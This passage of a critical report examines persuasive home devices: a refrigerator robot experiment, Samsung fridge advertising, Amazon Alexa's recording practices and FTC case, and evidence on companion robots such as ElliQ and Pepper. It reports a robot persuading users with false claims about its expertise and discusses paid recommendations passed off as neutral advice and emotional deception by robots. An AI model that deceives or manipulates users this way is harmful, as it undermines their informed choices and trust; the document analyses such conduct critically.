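The recommendations increased people's choices of the recommended item by about 1.7 snacks out of five, but their choices of healthy food by only about 0.8. Since every recommended item was healthy, roughly half of the first increase came from people choosing it over another healthy snack, such as oats over an apple, which did little to make their choices healthier.

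Both estimates are imprecise. Given the spread that *Relational Appliances* reports, the 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from about 0.6 to 2.8 snacks. For healthy snacks, it runs from 0.2 fewer to 1.9 more. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people follow the robot's recommendations, at least in one sitting, but it does not establish whether they eat better as a result. Participants' answers to a questionnaire on food choices also did not change significantly between the start and end of the session.

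The participants had limited room for improvement. They were between 20 and 36 years old, nearly all were students, and on average they rated the importance of a healthy diet at 8.4 out of 10. Even those who heard no advice took healthy snacks more than half the time. The rules also required participants to take a snack, although taking nothing may be the best choice for someone who isn't hungry.

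*Relational Appliances* interprets the faster choices as a sign that NOM reduced deliberation. That may be right, but the robot told the comparison group stories about refrigerators, which could have slowed them down. A third group with an ordinary refrigerator would have settled this and shown whether the robot's presence alone changes what people eat. One person in the comparison group noticed NOM looking at the yoghurt and began to wonder whether to have some, so the robot may have influenced both groups.

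The number of trips behind these figures is uncertain too. Twenty-one people making five trips each should give 105, but the paper reports that people accepted the invitation to chat on 85 of 95 trips. The percentages for each group match 37 of 40 trips and 48 of 55. If those counts are right, all ten missing trips came from the group that heard recommendations. The paper mentions 59 valid trips for the timings, but the statistical test it reports would need 90. That test also appears to treat each trip as independent, although one slow decider can contribute up to five slow trips, so the result for time is less certain than the p value suggests. The comparisons of food choices avoid this problem by using one average per person, but the missing trips could still shift those averages.

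People who considered a healthy diet less important followed the advice more often (r = -.48, p = .03). The researchers suggest that NOM may have had most influence on people with little motivation of their own, which would fit the theory about surface cues. However, a correlation of this size gives a p value of .03 only if all 21 participants are counted, including the eight who received no recommendations. For the 13 who did receive them, the p value would be about .10. The idea should be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

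### Relief, guilt and getting used to a face

The researchers interviewed 20 of the participants afterwards. Many said that they often stand at the refrigerator without knowing what they want, and that NOM spared them the decision. One hated having to work out what to eat and said that with the robot "I don't have to think about it". Others called it a kind of food manager. The interviewees generally felt that the final choice was still theirs, including when they ignored the advice.

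Reactions to feeling watched were more mixed. Some participants said they switched from an unhealthy snack to a healthier one because the robot had noticed them, and one thought the face "kind of really helped". Others felt uneasy, mainly because they did not know what NOM could perceive or remember. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since what NOM could perceive depended on three cameras and a person in another room.

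Some people felt mildly guilty after repeatedly taking less healthy food. But the researchers had designed the operator's script to avoid shaming anyone, and participants noticed. One who had rejected the suggestions said the robot "didn't make me feel bad about it". In the washing-machine experiments, people saved more energy when criticized than when praised, so a manufacturer might be tempted to make NOM harsher. Harsh criticism is riskier about food than about laundry, particularly in a household where someone has an eating disorder. This study provides no evidence about how such a person would react.

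Several participants were startled to find NOM's face among the groceries, and some called it "scary" or "skull-like" before it spoke. Within a few visits most had grown comfortable with it, and some described a "connection". Participants rated their relationship with NOM at an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale from complete stranger to close friend, which is high after half an hour of contact. A few thought NOM would be good company for someone living alone. Others didn't want a relationship with a refrigerator or objected to losing the shelf space.

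Some participants also began to look forward to opening the door. The researchers count this as a success, but a person who visits the refrigerator for company may eat more. The experiment could not detect this effect because it fixed the number of trips at five.

When asked whether they would want NOM in their own refrigerator, 13 of 17 people said yes, one said no, and three were unsure or set conditions. They answered before the researchers told them about the hidden operator, so they were judging a robot that seemed to notice things by itself. Some might have answered differently if they had known that a person was controlling it.

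### Did the robot respect people's autonomy?

The argument for NOM resembles the case for "nudges" that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in 2008. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people tend to choose differently, but it keeps every option available and is easy to avoid. Thaler and Sunstein add that it should leave people better off by their own standards. They argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food first, and that it may as well be fruit.

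NOM meets much of this description. All fourteen snacks stayed within reach, there was no penalty for refusing, and people refused on nearly half their trips. The robot made its recommendations openly. Most participants wanted to eat well, and several were glad of the help. It would be condescending to tell someone who dislikes choosing snacks to deliberate longer for the sake of their autonomy.

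Critics reply that keeping every option available protects only part of what people value. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that autonomy also includes control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. Someone who steers a person by exploiting flaws in how they decide can take away some of that control, even if every option remains.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion, though they regard only some nudges as manipulative. In one of their examples, the ride-hailing app Uber could tell drivers who tried to log off that they were $10 short of earning $330. The sum might be correct and the driver could still go home, but $330 was an arbitrary target, and the message worked by exploiting people's preoccupation with goals.

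These critics have a stronger case against NOM than against Uber, because several of NOM's lines were untrue. The researchers also designed the script to work before people had time to think about it. Although the robot spoke openly, participants had no way to tell that its expertise, its favour and its report about other volunteers came from a list of persuasion techniques.

The complaint that the robot shortened people's deliberation seems to me the weaker of the two, and it may not have shortened it at all. People who ask a dietitian for a meal plan also think less about food afterwards, but they exercised their autonomy when they chose whom to trust. The robot's false claims are harder to defend because they undermine that choice. A participant who lets a "certified nutrition robot" decide is relying on a qualification that may not exist. Being satisfied later doesn't fix this, because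 they were satisfied with the robot as it had described itself.

*Relational Appliances* did not compare the five appeals with one another or with a plain recommendation, so nobody knows how much the false claims influenced people's choices. A fair test would compare NOM's script with an equally short one that gives a true nutritional reason. If people followed both equally often, the false claims would serve no purpose. If they followed the honest script less often, designers would have to argue that a slightly better snack justifies a small deception several times a day.

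### Refrigerators on sale, and their advertisements

NOM's recommendations served a goal that most participants shared, but a refrigerator sold in shops may also serve other goals. Companies including Samsung, LG and Hisense sell models with touchscreens, and Samsung's Family Hub range now combines food tracking with advertising.

In April 2025, a Samsung executive said the company had "no plans" for advertisements on its appliance screens (Rogelberg, 2025, *Samsung confirms it will begin showing you advertisements*). By September, Samsung had confirmed a US trial of advertisements on certain refrigerators from a range that starts at about 1,800 dollars. The software update that brought the advertisements also improved the camera system that identifies food. According to Samsung, the system could now recognise 37 kinds of fresh food and up to 50 packaged products that the user had saved.

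The advertisements appear on the door's screen when nobody is using it, beside information such as the weather. The first promoted only Samsung's own products, but MacRumors' *If You Thought Ads in Apple Maps Was Bad* (2025) reported that Samsung seemed to be planning to accept other advertisers. EMARKETER's *Samsung turns smart fridges into a new home ad channel* identified an opportunity for grocery brands in particular.

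Owners can switch the advertisements off by following the steps in Samsung's *How to turn off ads on a Family Hub smart fridge*. At first, this also removed the weather and other information on the same panel. *Samsung has finally seen the light about ads on its smart fridges* (Android Authority, 2025) reported in November that an owner could now keep the weather forecast without the advertisements. *What Can You Actually Use A Smart Refrigerator's Touchscreen For?* (Stinson, 2026) still mentioned the advertisements in December 2026 as something buyers have to put up with on some Samsung models.

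Meanwhile, the tracking has become more detailed. In May 2026, Samsung (2026) announced a refrigerator update that uses Google's Gemini model to identify more foods and read text on packaging. The refrigerator analyses what a household uses, alerts people when a frequent purchase is running low and suggests recipes. It can also recognise a family member's voice and show that person's sleep and activity data. A feature called FoodNote gives a weekly summary of what Samsung called "food intake patterns".

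There is no public evidence that the food records determine which advertisements people see. Samsung states that the advertisements are "contextual or non-personal" and that the refrigerators do not track consumers or collect personal information. The second half of that statement seems inconsistent with a product that identifies its users by voice and reports on their eating, unless Samsung means it to cover only the advertising. The company has also described its plans differently to advertisers. AdExchanger's *Samsung Might Be Putting Ads On Their Smart Fridges After All* reports that, at an industry presentation in New York, Samsung's advertising division spoke of testing "personal ads" on refrigerator doors and of reaching every screen in the connected home.

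Samsung's advertisements are panels on a screen, and its voice assistant, Bixby, mostly carries out requests such as making round ice. Neither is much like NOM, whose face looks a person in the eye and recommends yoghurt. The restocking alerts are more similar, because they arrive unprompted and concern particular foods. But they tend to preserve a household's habits, whereas NOM tried to change them. If a family eats a lot of chocolate pudding, the system may suggest buying more.

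All the parts of a commercial NOM therefore exist, and several are already together in one refrigerator. Such a product would detect when yoghurt was actually running out, and a yoghurt company would have reason to pay for the reminder. NOM's script already recommended oats by brand name. The researchers chose that brand for its nutritional grade, but a user would hear the same sentence if the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

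## Amazon's Alexa: what a voice assistant records and whom it serves

Amazon runs both a voice assistant, Alexa, and the shop that Alexa orders from. People talk to Alexa mainly through Echo speakers, which Amazon has sold since 2014. It had sold well over 100 million of them by 2023. Alexa+ is a newer version of the assistant that uses generative AI. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of customers were using its "new Alexa experiences", and that they talked to Alexa two to three times more than before.

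An ordinary Echo has no face, and until recently most models had no camera. Its influence depends more on what Amazon knows about a household and which product or programme Alexa mentions first than on eye contact.

### From the kitchen to Amazon's servers

An Amazon Echo's microphones stay on so that the speaker can respond to a wake word, usually "Alexa". When someone says, "Alexa, add nappies to the shopping list," software in the speaker detects the first word, turns on a light or plays a tone, and starts streaming the sound to Amazon's computers. These convert the speech into text and carry out the request. Amazon then has both an audio file and a transcript, as described in the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

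Sometimes a sound other than the wake word activates the speaker. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls this a "false wake" and describes a second check meant to prevent it, but that check runs in the cloud, so it can only catch a mistake after some of the sound has left the house. Two people arguing in the next room could easily miss the warning light or tone. Their voices may then appear in the account's history, where the account holder can play or delete the recording.

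Software handles requests to Alexa, but people have listened to some of the recordings afterwards. According to an article on techyes.pages.dev, Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that thousands of workers, many of them contractors, had access to Alexa recordings and transcripts. Amazon said they annotated the material to help improve Alexa.

Users can limit these records in several ways. The table draws on three Amazon pages: *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*; the instructions in *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*; and the British privacy page, *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*.

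| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone button | Cuts power to the microphones and turns off presence detection | Nobody can use Alexa by voice |
| "Don't save" | Deletes old recordings and stops Amazon from keeping new ones | Audio still goes to Amazon, and transcripts stay until they have been inactive for 30 days |
| Automatic deletion | Removes recordings older than 3 or 18 months | Newer recordings stay |
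| Deletion in the app | Removes chosen recordings and transcripts | The account holder has to remember to do it |

Deleting a recording doesn't undo what Alexa did in response. Amazon's Brian Huseman defended this in 2019, saying customers would not expect deleting a recording to cancel the task itself. That is reasonable for an alarm, but it means traces of a request can remain after the recording is deleted.

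The controls also depend on people knowing about them. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 117 papers and found that many users did not know they could replay and delete their recordings. Some were unsure whether the mute button silenced the microphone or the loudspeaker. People coped by unplugging the device or making sensitive requests some other way.

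Other companies may also receive data through "skills", the apps that outside developers write for Alexa. In one test that the review describes, researchers submitted skills that broke Amazon's and Google's rules. Amazon certified all of them, and Google certified 39%.

### The case over children's recordings

Before the US government took Amazon to court, a group of children's advocates filmed a test of the Echo Dot Kids Edition. Courthouse News reported that a child asked the speaker to remember several facts about her, including a walnut allergy. An adult then tried to delete everything. When the child asked what Alexa remembered, it still mentioned the walnut allergy. Amazon said the product complied with the law.

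The law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires online services for children under 13 to inform parents about the data they collect, obtain consent, delete the data on request and keep it no longer than is reasonably necessary. In May 2023, the Justice Department filed a complaint on behalf of the FTC, accusing Amazon of breaking this law and deceiving Alexa users of all ages. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles at the time.

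By default, Amazon kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if nobody had used the account for years. It gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to respond to their requests, to let parents review them and to improve speech recognition. The government answered that a response takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. Improving speech recognition had the most obvious commercial value, because children speak differently from adults and their recordings were useful for training Alexa to understand them.

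The allegations about deletion were more serious, because they concerned people who had chosen to delete their data. Until mid-2019, when a user asked Amazon to delete a recording, it deleted the audio but kept the transcript and used it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the user's screen along with the "play" button, so a parent had no way to discover that Amazon still had it. For about a year from August 2018, some 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need for it. Amazon also kept some location data that users had asked it to delete, and it was still finding such errors in early 2022.

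Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that parents could see and delete what their children had said. The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

In July 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ended the case with its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*. Amazon must delete child profiles that have been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them, and must explain its retention practices to users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The FTC added that once someone has asked Amazon to delete data, the company may not use that data to create or improve a product. The penalty equalled about 35 minutes of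 Amazon's revenue, which the complaint put at more than $380 billion a year.

The terms the two agencies announced do not limit how long Amazon may keep an adult's recordings if the adult never asks Amazon to delete them. The settlement mainly holds Amazon to its promises, and it leaves adults to find the settings themselves.

### The end of processing at home

Until March 2025, some owners could choose a setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", that processed Alexa commands inside the speaker instead of sending their voices to Amazon. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only three models had it, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

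Amazon told the affected customers that its new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It also said fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had chosen the option, according to KIRO 7. Amazon moved those customers to "Don't save recordings", a setting that sends audio to the cloud but deletes it after processing.

The 0.03% figure is weak evidence that people did not care. Many Echo owners had a model without the option, and the others had to find it in the settings. The review by Seymour and colleagues suggests that few people know these settings well.

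The technical reason is plausible for Alexa+, since large language models need far more computing power than an old speaker has. It doesn't explain why a request to set a timer, which those three Echo models could process themselves, now has to go to the cloud. Running one system for everyone is probably simpler and cheaper for Amazon. The 2026 Echo Dot has a chip for on-device AI, but Amazon promotes it for detecting conversation and filtering out background noise, not for keeping requests at home.

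Users who refuse storage also lose some features. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that the change disabled Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, and The Conversation (2025) described a wider loss of personalised features. A couple who don't want Amazon to keep their recordings therefore lose a feature that could help separate their calendars.

Deleting recordings has become harder since the settlement. In its 2023 response to the case, Amazon mentioned that customers could say "Alexa, delete what I just said". According to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, this no longer works with Alexa+, so someone who notices that Alexa has recorded a quarrel by mistake has to delete the recording in the app or on the website.

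### What Alexa+ remembers and sells

Amazon introduced Alexa+ in Japan in October 2026 with a staged conversation, which the news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) transcribes. The presenter asked for a table for four at "my favourite restaurant", and Alexa+ began checking a sushi restaurant without asking which restaurant that was. This is convenient, and it means Amazon stores the preference.

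Earlier in the same conversation, the presenter asked what one needs for mountain climbing, and Alexa+ listed boots, rainwear and a compass, among other things. The presenter then asked it to recommend rainwear and, in a third request, told it to put the second item in the Amazon shopping cart. This was not pressure, since the presenter made every request, but Amazon's shop was the only one in the conversation.

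Alexa+ can also start conversations. When Amazon announced it in the United States in February 2025, one of the company's examples was Alexa+ telling users that a gift they had wanted to buy was on sale. Such a message is a service to someone who asked for a price alert, but it is closer to a well-timed advertisement if the person only mentioned the gift once, three weeks earlier.

By November 2026, some US customers could also shop by texting a contact named "Alexa Shopping". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, reported that the service reorders goods, tracks prices and makes purchases, and that Amazon expected to add millions of customers within weeks. Amazon has not said whether the replies will include advertisements.

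Amazon has a strong incentive to include advertisements in Alexa's conversations. Its advertising revenue grew from $2.95 billion in 2016 to $78 billion a year, according to *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (Rijo, 2026). In July 2025 the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising could play a role in longer conversations with Alexa+, by helping people discover products and bringing in revenue.

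Advertising in a spoken answer would differ from advertising on a web page. A shopper looking at a screen can see twenty kettles at once and skip the ones marked "sponsored", but there is time to name only one or two aloud, and the listener has to ask for the rest. Whoever decides the order therefore has more influence than they would on a web page, even if everything the assistant says is true.

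There is some evidence that people follow Alexa+'s suggestions more readily than its predecessor's. It comes from *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026), which covers Amazon's television system, where Alexa+ is now included at no extra cost on every device in the United States. If the 40% is a relative increase, a viewer who used to accept one suggestion in five would now accept a little more than one in four. The suggestions may be better, since a system that understands "something funny but not too long" should find more suitable films, or viewers may be searching less. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and choosing a film is a much smaller decision than choosing a mattress or an insurance policy. Still, the increase suggests that the first place in Alexa's answers has become more valuable to anyone who might pay for it.

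The people Seymour and colleagues interviewed in Britain had noticed this conflict of interest before generative AI arrived. Some thought an assistant that makes it easiest to buy from one vendor works directly against its user's wishes. One, who ran a car maintenance business, said his customers go to the mechanic they prefer, even when another would be cheaper or more convenient. Another could accept limited choice as long as the company did not abuse its market position.

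Researchers have paid much less attention to conflicts of interest, which were the main subject of only one of the 117 papers in the 2023 review. If Alexa+ presented a paid recommendation for a kettle as the best match for the user's needs, that would be manipulation, because it would deceive the user about why they were hearing it. A labelled advertisement for the kettle would not be manipulation.

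### Friend, object or observer

People treat Alexa in different ways at different times. Pradhan and colleagues, whose work the 2023 review summarises, placed Echo speakers in the homes of seven older adults for three weeks. The participants treated the assistant as a person during sociable exchanges and as an object at other times. Other studies in the review found that people mostly call it "it" but sometimes switch to "she". Some keep using personal language after they learn how Alexa works, which suggests that they do so more from habit than from a mistaken belief about the system.

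We can't tell from seven people how common this is, and 94% of the reviewed studies with human participants took place mainly in Europe and North America. The switching still matters for privacy, because people are cautious in different ways around a person in the room and a machine that stores data.

One of the British interviewees explained why Alexa "occupies a room". He said he was bothered by "having the entity that speaks back to you", not by the microphone. Phones have microphones too, but few people feel that a phone is present with them in this way.

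*Conversational Agents and Personal Privacy Harms Case Study* (Mooradian, 2024) isolates this feeling using a fictional device, iSoph, which observes its owner through cameras and reads everything on the owner's computer. It never sends data out and cannot be hacked, and the owner is certain of both. The usual objections to surveillance, such as identity theft or a leak to an employer, therefore do not apply.

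One afternoon, iSoph tells its owner in a human voice that they have spent a lot of time on social media, gives the exact hours and minutes, and says they should read more books. The owner may welcome one such comment. After weeks of them, Mooradian argues, the owner may feel watched and judged, and may stop doing harmless things in private. Mooradian, like Nass and colleagues, thinks these social responses are largely automatic, so knowing that iSoph is a program does not fully prevent them.

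The argument persuasively explains how such a feeling could arise, but it is a thought experiment rather than a measurement. It also depends on behaviour that designers can change. Presenting the same facts in a weekly chart would involve as much monitoring but probably cause less unease. An Echo that only answers requests resembles iSoph very little, but the resemblance grows if it remembers preferences and brings up purchases unprompted, and unlike iSoph it sends what it hears to a company.

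A friendly voice can also make people less careful. According to the 2023 review, people find it satisfying to talk to an assistant socially, which can mask the device's drawbacks. A woman who would never type her worries about money into a form on Amazon's website might mention them to Alexa while cooking. The same person may feel uneasy in the first week and talk freely by the twentieth. Talking freely is the greater privacy risk, since unease at least prompts people to press the microphone button.

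### A year under observation in Helsinki

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) studied how people in ten volunteer households in Finland adapted to long-term monitoring. The researchers installed video cameras and microphones and logged the use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, televisions, DVD players and shops' customer cards. Twelve residents filled in a monthly questionnaire and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

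According to the university's announcement, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), all but one of the twelve participants felt annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger. On a standard scale, the effects were less severe than those of depression or alcoholism. One household left the study after six months because its members could no longer bear the loss of privacy.

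Almost everyone changed their behaviour to control what the system could detect. Some hid from the sensors, and others did certain things outside the home. The Baltimore Times later reported that some went to internet cafés to avoid the computer logging. The cameras troubled people most when they captured nudity, sex or physical appearance. To the researchers' surprise, computer logging was just as disturbing, because it exposed private conversations. The logging result seems more relevant to a voice assistant, which keeps transcripts of what people ask.

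After about three months the reactions levelled off, and ten of the twelve residents eventually got used to the monitoring. Oulasvirta and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the residents' new routines, and observe that people can get used to surveillance even while they oppose it. An unexpected visitor could disrupt these routines, and then the residents had to think about the cameras again. A family that no longer complains about a device may still object to it and have changed its habits to avoid it, for example by arguing in the garden.

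The study had twelve participants and no comparison group, so we can't infer from it how often such reactions occur. The participants had answered an internet advertisement, so they were probably more tolerant of monitoring than most people. But they were also monitored far more than Echo owners are, since the cameras recorded continuously and an Echo should transmit only after its wake word. An Echo also gives people less reason to adapt, because they may forget a loudspeaker on a bookshelf for months, whereas someone who undresses in front of a camera knows what it records.

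### Those who did not choose the device

The volunteers in Helsinki had agreed to take part, but many people within range of an Echo have not. Choe and colleagues surveyed 475 people for *Living in a Glass House*, asking what they do at home that they would not want a device to record. The answers in a presentation by Choe (2011) include walking about in underwear, arguing, crying, snacking and sneaking into the kitchen. Several of these are audible, and most eventually involve other members of the household.

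Partners who share a speaker often share its history too, because Alexa keeps a single log of everyone's requests, an issue raised in interviews by Seymour and colleagues. If one partner asks about divorce lawyers, the other may come across the question while looking for a recipe. Visitors and children can also give commands, so many households have turned off voice purchasing.

According to the 2023 review, voice assistants mostly fit into a household's existing order. One study found that continued use improved harmony within families. But when an assistant strengthens the existing order, it does so even if that order is harmful. The review singles out violent relationships and rented rooms, where someone other than the person living with the device may control it. Relatives who can see an older person's data have similar power, even when they mean well.

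Amazon's newest speakers increase that power. Buyers can get an Echo Studio with a camera for $30 more than the ordinary model. It can recognise a box of cereal and help reorder it, and it lets the account holder look into the room from elsewhere through the Alexa app. Amazon describes its new bedside clock as "camera-free", which suggests that it expects customers to object to a camera beside the bed.

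Frik and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States about cameras in their employers' homes. The difference in power between them and their employers affected whether the workers wanted to set conditions on how the footage was used, and whether they felt able to. A worker who needs the job may say that the camera is fine, so her agreement is weak evidence of what she would accept freely.

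Asking people is still better than not asking. Kraemer and colleagues point out that many households coordinate shared devices successfully, and that designers can learn from them as well as from the conflicts. A host can mention the speaker and press the microphone button when friends arrive. This works among people who can object without losing anything. Children, tenants and cleaners need rules that do not depend on the goodwill of the account holder. (Toys that record children raise the same problem more sharply.)

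Household robots with remote operators go further than Alexa, because a person may be watching live. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. For chores that NEO had not yet learned, 1X planned to let an employee with a virtual-reality headset see through the robot's cameras and control its arms. The company promised that owners would approve these sessions, could declare rooms off limits and could have the software blur people in the operator's view. The operator could still see medicine or a letter on the table, however, and the owner's approval does not cover guests. With Alexa, people may feel that someone is in the room when only software is responding, whereas they might ignore NEO while a stranger is watching them through its cameras.

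## Companion robots for older people living alone

Companion robots combine conversation with practical help, such as reminders to take medicine. Their makers aim them largely at older people who live alone. One of the few on sale that can hold a conversation is ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. ElliQ's designers wanted it to speak first, whereas Alexa mostly waits for someone to say its name. For someone who lives alone, the robot may be the only voice in the house on a given day, so attachment and dependence are more serious possibilities than with an ordinary appliance.

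### A robot that speaks first

ElliQ looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It has no face and can't leave the table, but its head swivels towards the user and lights up during conversation. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has had one for about four years. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it greets him in the morning, asks how he slept and may suggest a workout. It can also remind users to take their medicine, show them pictures of the Grand Canyon or connect them to a relative by video.

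Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, explain that the software uses the user's responses to earlier suggestions, the mood their words seem to express and the time of day to determine when to speak. One co-author, Dor Skuler, is chief executive of the company that makes ElliQ. The paper treats frequent, varied and deep conversation as a sign that the user trusts the robot, so a person who had become dependent on ElliQ would look like a success.

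A robot that starts conversations also needs more sensing than one that only answers. According to the privacy policy on the ElliQ website, cameras and microphones monitor the robot's surroundings to detect whether the user is nearby and decide whether to start a conversation. The robot also keeps what it learns. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, one user in Maryland says it remembers her cat's name.

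Some people in the early programmes were surprised or annoyed when the robot started conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots rude, intrusive or patronising. Niemiec likes his robot but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. McKnight's Senior Living reports that users accepted 60% of ElliQ's suggestions, so they evidently feel able to refuse.

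Others take time to get used to ElliQ. Jan Worrell, who lives alone on the coast of Washington State, was one of them, according to *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026), which profiles her at 85. When she was 83, she introduced the robot to Banse (2023) as her "roommate" in *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?*

### What New York's figures measure

The New York State Office for the Aging gives ElliQ to older residents for free. Florida, Michigan and Washington have provided it too, but in 2024 only New York offered it statewide, at a cost of about $700,000 a year, according to West Hawaii Today's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024).

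The state planned to place 834 robots, and Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had received one by that September. Later counts differ: Newsday reports more than 800 recipients, while Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) cites an Associated Press figure of roughly 750 robots out of about 900. The programme still seems to be running, since an Intuition Robotics executive listed it in August 2026 among those that provide free robots.

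ElliQ's most quoted result appears in the title of NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics' *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). Broadbent and colleagues repeat the figure but do not explain how NYSOFA calculated it. It may be the share of users who felt less lonely, rather than how much their loneliness fell, and some of those users could still have been very lonely.

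The 95% comes from 107 people who had kept ElliQ for at least 30 days. The study describes no comparison group, so the figure can't show how many would have felt better anyway, for example as grief eased after a death. The figure also leaves out anyone who gave up within the first month, and Broadbent and colleagues don't report how many did.

An earlier survey across several programmes gives more information about the people who did not respond. The company approached 278 users and 173 answered. Those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who did not. Of the respondents, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. If none of the non-respondents felt that way, the share among all 278 users would be about 50%.

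The way the questions were asked may have raised the scores further. Broadbent and colleagues explain that ElliQ itself presents the questionnaire on loneliness and well-being. Users may give kinder answers out of politeness, as students seemed to do with a computer in the study by Nass and colleagues. Heyselaar did not replicate that effect, but people are more likely to be polite to a robot that has said good morning every day for a month than to a desktop computer. A researcher could ask the same questions by telephone instead.

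The engagement figures are also less impressive than they first appear, because New York's users interacted with ElliQ about 37 times a day but for a total of only 23 minutes, or about 37 seconds each time. Many of these exchanges must be greetings, reminders and short answers. LeadingAge reports that companionship accounted for half of use, and health and wellness for 24%.

Controlled studies of other robots are more informative, though small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group relative to the control group. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found only four robot studies. In one, participants raised a parrot-shaped robot from an egg, and their loneliness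 scores differed significantly from a control group's. Neither result shows whether a robot helps more than a weekly call from a volunteer.

Results from South Korea are less encouraging. Local governments there give older people who live alone a Hyodol, a soft talking doll that looks like a small grandchild. Researchers sorted its users into three groups by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression fell in some of the groups, but not by a statistically significant amount. Unlike ElliQ, which is designed to look after its user, the doll is meant to be looked after. Some people may find this comforting and others childish.

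A trial of ElliQ with a proper comparison group would help, and Broadbent and colleagues call for one. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was still recruiting older adults for a study of whether the robot helps them manage their health at home (UTMB, 2026).

### Eight lessons from Pepper

Surveys of satisfied users reveal little about emotional deception or attachment. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tried to observe both over time. They took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to two retirement villages in England, where it taught residents about the Seven Wonders of the Ancient and Modern Worlds. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks.

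The researchers recruited 17 people. They excluded two because of low scores on a cognitive test, and a third could not finish. The remaining 14 were between 61 and 90 years old. Ten had four sessions with an emotionally expressive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in either order. The other four people had the neutral version throughout.

The expressive Pepper raised its pitch, talked faster, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements when its words were happy, and did the opposite when they were sad. The script was otherwise fixed, so if a participant described a pleasant trip to Greece, Pepper would answer "That sounds nice" and return to the statue of Zeus. An experimenter prompted it to continue at the right moments because speech recognition was too unreliable.

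Van Maris and colleagues measured deception indirectly. They reasoned that if people found the expressive robot more intelligent or more like a social being, its displays might be misleading them. They used two standard questionnaires covering 13 such qualities. To measure attachment, they adapted a nine-statement questionnaire about people's bonds with objects. Participants completed the questionnaires after the fourth and eighth sessions and at a final meeting without the robot.

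| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot seemed like a social being | Ten who met both versions, four who met only the neutral one | Higher among the ten (p = .046) |
| All 13 qualities | The same ten people, after expressive and after neutral sessions | No significant difference |
| Overall attachment | The ten and the four | No significant difference (p = .34) |
| "I have feelings for Pepper" | The ten and the four | Higher among the ten (p = .04) |
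| Overall attachment over time | All 14 | No significant change (p = .61) |

Van Maris and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that some deception may have occurred, but it is a weak sign. If the scales were independent, comparing 13 qualities would produce at least one p value below .05 by chance about half the time. In the more direct test, where the same ten people rated both versions, their ratings did not differ. A person can also find a robot lively company without believing anything false about it.

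Attachment was low for five people, medium for seven and high for two. The two high scorers reached that level by the fourth session, after roughly half an hour of contact in total, and stayed there. Both had met the expressive robot, but so had ten of the fourteen participants, so chance alone would put both high scorers in that group about half the time.

These two also reported more trust in Pepper than the people with low attachment did, averaging 3.75 against 2.75 on a five-point scale. This pattern would matter for a robot giving health advice, because a user who is fond of it may check its advice less, but two people are too few to establish the pattern.

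In the interviews, four participants expected to miss Pepper, including two whose questionnaires showed low attachment. Three participants, including the two who were highly attached, considered the robot emotionally deceptive once the researchers had explained the term. All three found this acceptable because they felt a robot without emotional displays would be too machine-like. Most of the others said they knew it was a machine.

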